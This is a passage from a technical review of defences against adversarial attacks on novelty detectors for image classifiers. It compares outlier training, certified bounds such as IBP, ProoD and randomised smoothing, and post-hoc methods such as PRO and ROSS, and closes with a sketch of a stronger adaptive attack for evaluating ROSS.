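When some CIFAR-10 classes were held back as novel, ALOE and ATD scored close to chance even without an attack, and worse than adversarial training without outliers. In the same paper's ordinary OOD tests, where the novel images came from other datasets, ATD scored 94.3%. ATD seems to have learned from its outliers to recognise images from a different dataset, which does not help when the novel class comes from the same dataset as the known ones.

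#### Doing without outliers

Li and colleagues' alternative, sharpness-aware geometric defence (SaGD), needs no outliers. They train the network behind MGP-Maha, which uses two kinds of curved space, on known images attacked with Jitter. Adversarial training tends to produce a rugged loss that is hard to minimise, so they also search for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. The familiarity score is the negative of the distance to the kth nearest training image.

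The results look much better than those of any other defence. Li and colleagues averaged over unaltered images and five attacks at 8/255:

| Known data | Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 94.8% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 77.4% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 87.6% | 49.9% |

However, these attacks again target the label, not the distance that SaGD uses as its score. PGD even slightly raised the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100, from 87.3% to 88.1%, which a working attack on the detector should not do. SaGD may well be robust, but these figures show only that it withstands attacks on the label, as OSAD did in its first evaluation. An attack that moved novel images towards their nearest training neighbours would be a fairer test.

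#### Generating the outliers

RODEO's answer to the objection is to make outliers to order, starting from nothing but the known images and the names of their classes. The process has four steps:

1. A language tool finds words close in meaning to each known class, such as "nail" for "screw", and a filter removes words that are too close. Phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw", join the list.
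2. An image generator adds noise to a picture of a known class and then removes it gradually, while CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, steers the result towards one of the new words.
3. A second filter discards pictures that still match the known class.
4. The classifier learns the known classes plus one extra class for the generated outliers, with attacks on both groups during training.

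The amount of added noise varies at random, so the outliers range from close to the original picture to far from it. The output for the extra class is the novelty score.

*RODEO* argues that training outliers must be varied and close to the known images, and proves both points for simple bell-shaped distributions. Suppose a single measurement averages 0 for known images and 4 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. If the training outliers also average 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the attacker can get 6.7% of each group across it. If the outliers average 6, the boundary moves to 3. The attacker can then get only 0.6% of known images rejected but 30.9% of novel images accepted, so distant outliers make false familiarity attacks easier.

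The outliers need enough variety to surround the known images, because novel images can differ from known ones in any direction. If all the outliers lie on one side, the detector can accept everything on the other side.

The experiments on this point used a related task in which a single class is known and all the others in the dataset are novel. *RODEO* kept the training the same and changed only the source of the outliers. The cells give AUROCs in per cent without and with an attack:

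| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| Dream-OOD (another generator) | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 62.4 / 22.7 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

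On CIFAR-10, generated outliers were hardly better than ImageNet photographs. They helped most with digits and medical scans, which look little like everyday photographs. Dream-OOD's generated outliers did worse on average than ImageNet photographs, even though its image generator was trained on five billion examples.

So generated outliers can replace a hand-picked collection, but they don't fully restore the open-set premise. The CLIP model that guides RODEO was trained on 67 million examples, which probably include many of the classes that the tests treat as novel. The word search may also suggest those classes. For a classifier that knows cars but not trucks, "truck" is an obvious neighbouring word, and the generator could then produce the class that the test holds back. This helps an operator, because the most likely confusions are the ones worth training on, but it makes the results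 weaker evidence about classes that nobody thought of. A fairer test would use novel classes that neither the word list nor the image generator could have covered.

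## Can a familiarity score be guaranteed to stay within bounds?

Researchers can prove limits on a familiarity score, but the limits so far are weak or cover only very small perturbations. The results for adversarial training came from running attacks, so a stronger attack could still lower them. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no attack within the perturbation budget can push the score past a stated value.

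A defence that withstands one set of attacks can still fail against another, as ATOM and ACET show. *ATOM* reported near-perfect AUROCs for both defences under attacks of 8/255. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the same published networks with a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.6/255, using several attacks from varied starting points. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel images, ATOM's AUROC fell from 99.6% to 8.6%, while ACET's held up at 87.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, both defences fell to 0.2% or less.

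Attacks give only an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. A proof gives a lower limit, called the guaranteed AUROC, which is calculated by replacing each novel image's score with the highest value the proof allows. Ordinary networks have a guaranteed AUROC of 0, which means nobody has a useful proof for them.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network with a range. Each pixel value starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges for its outputs:

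upper = ReLU(W₊ · upper_in + W₋ · lower_in + b)

lower = ReLU(W₊ · lower_in + W₋ · upper_in + b)

W₊ contains the layer's positive weights and W₋ its negative weights, with zeros elsewhere in both. An output is highest when the inputs with positive weights are high and the inputs with negative weights are low.

Take a single unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5), with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.4 and a budget of 0.1. Its unaltered output is 0.3. The input ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, so the bounds are

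upper = ReLU(2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.8

lower = ReLU(2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.5) = ReLU(−0.2) = 0

An attacker can reach both values, so these bounds are exact. The bounds on later layers are looser because IBP ignores the links between units. Suppose two units both copy x₁, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP combines the highest value of one copy with the lowest value of the other and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds too wide to be useful unless training keeps them narrow.

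### Training for a low ceiling

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein trained networks in this way in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, and called the method GOOD. IBP gives an upper bound Dₖₗ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. These bounds limit the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of any altered version of the image:

MSP(x + δ) ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ)

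With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, MSP is at most 1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−0.5)), or about 0.155, which is close to its minimum of 0.1.

GOOD adds a penalty on outliers to the usual loss on known images:

E_known[ CE(f(x), y) ] + κ · E_out[ log(1 + D²/2) ]

D is the largest of the bounds Dₖₗ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm is necessary because early in training the bounds can be thousands of times larger than the loss on known images. Both κ and ε start small and grow gradually.

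Like outlier exposure, this penalty controls the maximum logit score (MLS) only indirectly. IBP could also put an upper bound on MLS, but GOOD's guarantees are for MSP.

One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. For a GOOD network, the proof shows that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value can raise the photograph's MSP to 22.7%. The table gives AUROCs for whole datasets:

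| Known data | Novel data | Version | Budget | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Digits | Clothing | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Digits | Letters | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD-100 | 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

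GOOD-100 applies the worst-case penalty to every outlier. On CIFAR-10 this hurts ordinary detection, because the outlier collection contains some pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. Forcing low confidence on those pictures lowers confidence on known images too. GOOD-80 applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers that are easiest to bound, and an ordinary penalty to the rest.

For letters, the true worst case at that large budget could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%, so we learn very little from the proof. The attacked figures are also less stable than the proven ones. When Meinke and colleagues tested the published GOOD-80 network with their own attacks, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 63.9% instead of 48.2%, while the guaranteed value only changed from 42.3% to 42.5%.

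### Moving the proof to a separate network

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because IBP's bounds are too loose for deep ones. Its CIFAR-10 classifiers reach about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for an ordinary ResNet-18. When Meinke and colleagues tried the same training on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

Their own method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and proves limits on a small second network, the discriminator. This network estimates q, the probability that an image is known. If the classifier gives class k a probability cₖ, the combined output is

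pₖ = q · cₖ + (1 − q) / K

Since cₖ cannot exceed 1, a proven maximum for q also gives a ceiling on MSP:

MSP(x + δ) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q_max

With ten classes and a q_max of 0.2, the score cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, even if the attack makes the classifier completely certain. IBP has to bound only the discriminator, which has five layers and a single output.

The discriminator learns from unaltered known images and from outliers scored at their IBP upper bound. The classifier then learns through outlier exposure, with the discriminator held fixed. The classifier alone is usually unsure about unaltered novel images, and the discriminator limits how far an attack can raise the familiarity score. ProoD also forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, which makes q fall towards zero in almost every direction far from the training data. This removes the overconfidence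 that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

With a budget of 0.01, Meinke and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

| Known data | Novel data | Outlier exposure, no attack | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 0.9% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
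| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

ProoD performs nearly as well as outlier exposure on unaltered images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.0%. Its guaranteed AUROCs are within a point of its AUROCs under attack, so a better proof could raise them by at most a point. The guaranteed AUROCs are close to chance or below it, and the attacks confirm that this weakness is real.

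The guarantee is even less useful at a fixed threshold. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as novel, ProoD's FPR95 was 48.0% without an attack and 99.7% under attack, and the proven upper bound was 99.9%. The proven maximum score for a typical novel image is below the MSP of many confident known images, which helps AUROC, but above the threshold needed to accept 95% of known images. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, can give useful guarantees for FPR95.

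### False novelty needs a floor

An upper bound on novel images' scores protects only against false familiarity. Ruling out false novelty would require a proof that a known image's score cannot fall below the threshold. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out such a proof because protecting known images usually lowers accuracy, and because they think some altered known images should arguably count as novel.

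ProoD's design may even give a false novelty attacker a new target, q, because its training doesn't protect q on known images. If an attack pushes q to zero, the combined output becomes uniform no matter how confident the classifier is.

Meinke and colleagues also combined ProoD with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. On altered CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC under attack was 75.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%. Most of this detector's apparent robustness came from the classifier, whose behaviour the proof does not cover. The combination also lost ProoD's main advantage, high accuracy, because it classified only 87.4% of images correctly.

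### Smoothing a score with random noise

Randomised smoothing can bound a score from above and below, and it works with any existing network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, scores each copy and combines the results. The guarantee depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

r = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

For a score between 0 and 1, such as MSP, the system can take the average. If the average over the noise is m, then after any perturbation of length r the new average lies between

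Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An average MSP of 0.30 with r/σ = 0.5 must stay between 0.15 and 0.49. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) goes further and uses the whole distribution of noisy confidence scores to prove a floor for the predicted class, which is the kind of bound that false novelty requires.

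Averaging the noisy scores puts no general limit on how far an attack can push MLS or the energy score. Neither has a fixed maximum, so a few extremely high scores could move the average by any amount. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solve this problem by taking the median instead. After a perturbation of length r, the new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores.

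The proof relies on a limit to how much a shift can change the probability of any event under Gaussian noise. Let t be the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores of noisy copies of the original image, so a noisy copy scores at most t with probability Φ(r/σ). After the image moves by r, this probability is still at least Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0), or one half, so the new median cannot exceed t. The same argument in reverse gives the lower bound.

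#### A small shift and a large one

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the perturbation has length 0.05, so r/σ is 0.5. The new median must then lie between the 31% and 69% quantiles of the original noisy scores. In a made-up example with a threshold of 5.5, a novel image's noisy scores have a median of 5.0 and a 69% quantile of 5.3, so no perturbation of this length can make the image pass. Nor can one cause a known image to be rejected if its 31% quantile is 5.8.

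A length of 0.05 is very small, however. It allows a change of about 13/255 to a single pixel value, but less than a quarter of one step if the attacker spreads it over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. Changing every value by ε gives a length of ε × √3072, or about 55ε:

| Change to every pixel value | Length r | r/σ at σ = 0.1 | Quantiles that limit the new median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.5% and 98.5% |
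| 2/255 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 0.0007% and 99.9993% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 17.4 | effectively 0% and 100% |

At 8/255, the attack moves the image by more than 17 standard deviations, which makes the guarantee uninformative. It only places the new median between the lowest and highest scores the noise could produce. Stoica and colleagues also take a median in ROSS, with the same σ, but they don't base its robustness on a certificate.

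More noise would narrow the quantiles. With σ = 1.74, they would be 16% and 84% at a budget of 8/255, but the noise would be larger than the 0 to 1 range of pixel values and would hide the image. Other kinds of noise don't solve this. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that any noise giving a per-pixel guarantee for every possible classifier must grow at least with the square root of the number of pixel values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice in this respect. The problem is worse for larger images, because a change of 8/255 to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 12.

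#### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can calculate the exact quantiles, so a system estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, it uses slightly more extreme scores than the formula requires. A certificate can still be wrong, with a small probability that the operator chooses in advance, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains for classifiers.

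Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image, so each prediction took 2,000 times as much computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still describes the time required as the main weakness of smoothing.

The tests of median smoothing used systems that locate objects in photographs, not familiarity scores. Smoothing lowered average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from 48.7% to 32.0% even without an attack. For attacks of length up to 0.36, the guaranteed average precision was only 4.2%. An actual attack lowered recall, the share of objects found, by just 1.1%, which suggests that the guarantee is very cautious. But the attack averaged its gradient over only five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

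### Denoising before scoring

Ordinary networks perform badly on noisy images, so later methods remove the noise from each copy first. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the usual procedure, diffusion denoised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. The smoothing guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier can be treated as one function.

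*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which appears to be the most recent method designed specifically for certified detection of novel images. DISTRO places a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and a per-pixel budget of 0.01, the average AUROC under attack rose from 64.2% for ProoD to 83.2% for DISTRO. The guaranteed AUROC stayed at about 59.5% because it depends only on the discriminator.

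The denoiser's random noise may account for some of the gain under attack. Franco and colleagues note that this randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. They used attack settings designed for ProoD, which has no randomness. The gap also narrowed when they retrained the methods on the same network design with the same outliers, with DISTRO scoring 71.7% and ProoD 64.6%.

They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, but this figure doesn't have the same meaning as ProoD's. If p is the largest class probability after averaging over the noise, their ceiling is

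p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

for perturbations shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and they apply it only when p is above one half. At p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, the ceiling is 0.80 for lengths up to 0.03. At p = 0.7 it is 1.12, which is no limit at all on a probability.

The calculation gives images with p of one half or less a score of 0, the best possible result for a novel image, without proving that their scores stay low. The earlier formula for an average MSP does not require p to exceed one half, so it could have given these images a valid upper bound. The calculation also uses upper bounds for the known images, but a test of false familiarity should use their actual scores. ATOM reaches 97.2% on this measure, yet its AUROC under the per-pixel attack was 44.7%.

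## Can an existing classifier be protected without retraining?

Adversarial and certified training both change the network, which takes time and often lowers accuracy. A post-hoc detector keeps the trained weights and changes only how the system computes the familiarity score. Stoica and colleagues designed one, called ROSS, to resist both attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it. On CIFAR-10, it prevents the near-total reversal caused by attacks with a budget of 8/255, but under those attacks it is still not much better than guessing.

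ROSS builds on older detectors that alter each image slightly and measure how its score changes. If the scores of known and novel images change differently, the change is evidence of which kind an image is.

### Nudging the score up

ODIN's small upward step, described earlier, raises the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The increase therefore measures how steep the score is around the image, and ODIN relies on gradients being larger for known images than for unknown ones.

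Liang and colleagues chose the step size from 21 values between 0 and 0.004, using 1,000 held-out images from each novel dataset. An operator who doesn't know the novel classes can't do this, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search so that it needs no novel images.

ODIN made its large gains on novel images from other datasets. In a test closer to open-set recognition, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as novel. ODIN raised AUROC only from 76.6% to 77.8% in that test, but raised it from 83.4% to 96.2% when the same network was tested on cropped TinyImageNet pictures.

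### Searching for the lowest score nearby

PRO, short for perturbation-rectified OOD detection, pushes the other way. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that small perturbations reduce the confidence of novel images more than that of known ones. PRO replaces the score S(x) with the lowest score it can find nearby:

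PRO(x) = min S(x + δ), for |δᵢ| ≤ ε

It approximates this minimum by taking up to seven small gradient steps and keeping the lowest score found, including the original, because a large step can overshoot and raise a novel image's score. In effect, the operator runs a weak false novelty attack on every image.

ODIN and PRO seem to make contradictory assumptions. In the linear approximation, an image with steeper gradients has a score that changes more in both directions, so if known images gain more from a step up, they should also lose more from a step down. The likely explanation is that Liang and colleagues compared known and novel images that had the same score, while Chen, Yeh and colleagues compared the two groups as a whole. Many known images have an MSP close to 1, where the softmax is nearly flat, so a step barely changes the score.

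This flatness also means that a larger fall in MSP doesn't necessarily add information. Suppose a known image has logits of 6, 2 and 1, a novel image has logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, and a perturbation lowers the top logit of each by 1. The known image's MSP falls from 0.976 to 0.936 and the novel image's from 0.821 to 0.629. The novel image's MSP falls far more, but the ranking is unchanged. PRO helps only if the perturbation changes the order of some images.

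On CIFAR-10 it does. These are AUROCs without an attack, averaged over novel datasets that resemble the known one. GEN is the entropy-based score from the earlier comparison:

| Known data | MSP | ODIN | PRO on MSP | GEN | PRO on GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% |

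ODIN does worse than plain MSP on all three. Chen, Yeh and colleagues explain that its upward step gives falsely high confidence scores to novel images that resemble known ones, while known images already score high and have little room to rise. PRO's advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the same perturbation then moves the scores of known images further and reduces the difference that PRO relies on.

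They also argue that PRO should work best on adversarially trained networks. If the average worst-case training loss on known images is below some value E, their lowest MSPs must average above exp(−E). A loss of 0.5, for example, gives a floor of 0.61. Novel images have no such floor because they play no part in training. PRO improved detection much more on LRR, a CIFAR-10 network, where it cut GEN's FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8%. But LRR comes from a list of networks that resist common image corruptions, so this result is weak evidence about training against deliberate attacks.

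### A reaction that mostly repeats the score

Enevoldsen and colleagues used the reaction alone as the score. Their adversarial reaction score is the change in the maximum logit score (MLS) after an attack:

reaction(x) = MLS(x′) − MLS(x)

They tried it with every combination of objective, direction and budget. The best version used a false novelty step on the 2-norm with a budget of 0.051 and reached an AUROC of 0.81, below the 0.83 of plain MLS.

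The drop in MLS under attack may add no information to the original MLS, even though it gives an AUROC of 0.81. Suppose the attack always removed half of an image's MLS. An image that scored 8 would lose 4 and one that scored 5 would lose 2.5, so ranking images by the drop would give the same order as ranking them by MLS. Small variations around this rule could then explain why the drop has a slightly lower AUROC than MLS.

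The measurements are close to this pattern because the reaction closely tracked the original MLS for both known and novel images. The reaction therefore adds little evidence about whether an image is known once the system has the image's MLS, so combining the two scores would probably not help much. Enevoldsen and colleagues say the relationship needs further analysis.

PRO's basic observation also conflicts with their finding that false novelty attacks tend to lower the MLS of known images more. The choice of score may explain this, because MLS has no upper limit that would keep the scores of confidently classified images stable. Chen, Yeh and colleagues likewise found softmax scores generally more stable than the energy score. Whether stability under perturbation indicates a known image therefore depends on the score and the network.

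### ROSS step by step

ROSS uses random noise instead of a gradient step, so it favours neither direction. Stoica and colleagues apply it to an existing score, such as MSP, as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median score, m.
4. Measure how far each score is from m, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is small when the scores are stable.
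5. Add a bonus for stability, but only if m is above a threshold s₉₅.

The threshold s₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed. The final score is

ROSS = min(m, s₉₅) + max(0, m − s₉₅) · (1 + λ / MAD)

with λ set to 0.05. If m is below the threshold, the second term is zero and the score is just the median. Without this condition, ROSS would reward novel images whose scores are stable but low.

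Here is a made-up example with MSP as the base score, s₉₅ = 0.60 and five copies instead of 25:

| Image | Scores of the copies | m | MAD | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.60 + 0.20 × 6 = 1.80 |
| Novel, unstable | 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.90 |
| Novel, stable | 0.39, 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

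The median alone can't separate the first two images, but the bonus does.

#### What the stability bonus adds

Under this formula, an image's ROSS score is always on the same side of s₉₅ as its median. The bonus only reorders images that are already above s₉₅. If an operator uses s₉₅ as a fixed threshold, ROSS therefore accepts the same images as the median alone. In the example, both detectors accept the unstable novel image.

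The bonus can still affect AUROC and results at any stricter threshold. On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images with GEN, it raised AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% and lowered FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. FPR95 can change only if the threshold for the test images was above s₉₅, which comes from separate validation images. With the energy score, the bonus lowered AUROC from 87.5% to 84.4%. With GEN on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made almost no difference.

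PRO's central hypothesis, that novel images have less stable scores, doesn't hold on every dataset. Ranking images by stability alone, with GEN as the base score, gave an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. Values below 50% mean that known images usually had less stable scores than novel ones. Stoica and colleagues connect this with PRO's weaker results on large problems.

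They didn't report how the median alone performs under attack. Most of the protection may therefore come from median smoothing, whose formal guarantee is uninformative at 8/255.

### How much protection does it give?

The attacks in the main tests were the same PGD attacks that Stoica and colleagues used on undefended detectors. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent, first with the known images' scores lowered, then with the novel images' scores raised:

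| Detector | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68 / 58 | 28 / 4 | 18 / 6 |
| ROSS on MSP | 78 / 78 | 52 / 53 | 38 / 38 |
| GEN | 72 / 57 | 26 / 4 | 4 / 6 |
| PRO on GEN | 82 / 73 | 56 / 11 | 4 / 4 |
| ROSS on GEN | 79 / 79 | 57 / 54 | 44 / 44 |

ROSS gives useful protection against these attacks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, it raises MSP's AUROC under the score-raising attack from 3.8% to 52.7%. This is a large gain, but the result is only slightly better than the 50% that a detector would get under any attack by giving every image the same score. At the FPR95 threshold, ROSS on MSP still accepts 89.8% of the altered novel images. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ROSS's AUROC is below 50% with every base score.

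ROSS probably helps because the noise moves each copy well away from the image the attacker optimised. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, while the noise typically moves it about 5.5. At that distance, the gradient may be quite different from the one that guided the attack.

PRO is much weaker against the raising attack than the lowering one. Stoica and colleagues attribute this to PRO searching only for lower scores. After a lowering attack, the known images' scores may already be near a local minimum, so PRO lowers the unaltered novel images' scores more. After a raising attack, the altered novel images may be on a flat, confident peak, so PRO lowers the unaltered known images' scores more, which can make the ranking worse.

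Even PRO's better results should be read with caution, because these attacks did not account for its search. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences for ordinary classifiers that, like PRO, run an iterative procedure on each new input. The reported robustness of all nine was overstated. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%, and another's from 51.0% to 3.7%. Four of the nine made the underlying classifier less robust.

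### What does ROSS cost?

The noise that disrupts an attack also makes ordinary images harder to recognise. These are AUROCs for ROSS on GEN with different amounts of noise, on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | No attack | Known lowered, 8/255 | Novel raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

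Stoica and colleagues chose noise of 0.1 as a compromise. They call the loss on clean images minimal, though it is 6.4 points compared with the lightest noise. With noise of 0.25, the detector is already poor without an attack, so the attack does little further damage.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues measured plain GEN on the same benchmark, with the same type of network and the same novel datasets. Its clean AUROC was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, so ROSS lowers clean AUROC by about 5.6 points. The drop is 3.1 points when the novel images come from CIFAR-100 and 13.2 points when they are house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the average falls from 80.2% to 69.8%. On ImageNet, ROSS stays within about a point of plain GEN, but Stoica and colleagues didn't attack ROSS there.

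Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, give a reason to expect such a trade-off. They analyse a toy classifier that separates two bell-shaped groups and whose inputs the defence shifts and blurs with noise:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
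| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many copies | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The noise protects this classifier only while it disturbs the classifier's answers, so adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restores accuracy but removes the protection. The analysis covers labels, not familiarity scores, but it suggests that retraining a network on noisy images to recover its clean AUROC could weaken ROSS.

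ROSS adds little running time because the graphics card processes the 25 copies together. On one card, scoring a CIFAR-10 image took 9.6 milliseconds with MSP and 11.4 with ROSS, an increase of about a fifth. ROSS still requires 25 times as much computation, so it would slow a system more if the hardware were already busy. Using five copies would reduce the computation and give nearly the same AUROC under attack as using 25.

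### Did the tests attack the right target?

In the main tests, the attacker followed the gradient of the base score on a single image without noise. This is the right attack on plain MSP, but it is not designed to keep the score high or low once ROSS adds noise.

Stoica and colleagues therefore tested ROSS on CIFAR-10 with an adaptive attack that targeted it directly. The attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the standard attack, with AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower.

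The ROSS paper's explanation is that the base score gives the attacker a precise gradient, whereas an average over noisy copies varies from one estimate to the next. It also cites Gao and colleagues' finding that EOT has no advantage over PGD unless the noise is 0.5 or more, while ROSS uses only 0.1.

Unreliable gradients plausibly explain why this attack was weak, especially with five copies, but that doesn't show that ROSS would resist a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a similar case where two adaptive attacks used to evaluate a defence did much worse than the standard one. It concludes that the adaptive attacks were not the most appropriate ones, and its own attack averages gradients over 40 random draws.

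Gao and colleagues' work also gives limited support. They took five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them again without averaging. At least 96% of the attacks succeeded, using 200 to 40,000 steps. But for the random defences, each step used a new random draw, so the attack still averaged over the randomness across steps. The standard attack on ROSS takes 40 steps and never includes the noise. Gao and colleagues also state that their result doesn't invalidate EOT for stronger adaptive tests.

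EOT may be no stronger than PGD even when a defence is sound. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports the same outcome for a randomised classifier, but supports it with 1,000-step attacks, ten random restarts, transferred attacks and a gradient-free attack. The main additional evidence for ROSS is that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade it within 8/255.

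ROSS may be vulnerable, because attackers broke an earlier detector that also measured how images react to noise. That detector, described in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, flagged images that were unusually stable under Gaussian noise, because ordinary PGD attacks tend to produce such images. The attackers gave each altered image the logits of a chosen target image and a similar reaction to noise. With 100 steps and 40 noisy samples per step, they succeeded every time. ROSS instead treats stability as a sign of familiarity, so stable images produced by an attack might even receive the bonus.

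#### A stronger attack on ROSS

An attacker who wants a novel image to pass at the threshold s₉₅ can ignore the bonus and only has to raise the median. Since the median depends on the middle copy or two, its gradient is erratic. The average score is easier to follow and will usually move the median with it:

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ S(x + δ + ηᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the noise in copy i, S is the base score and M is the number of copies the attacker uses. For false novelty, the attacker minimises the same quantity. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that this works with gradient descent because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. M doesn't have to match the number of copies in the detector. Using 100 copies instead of five would make the random error in the gradient about 4.5 times smaller.

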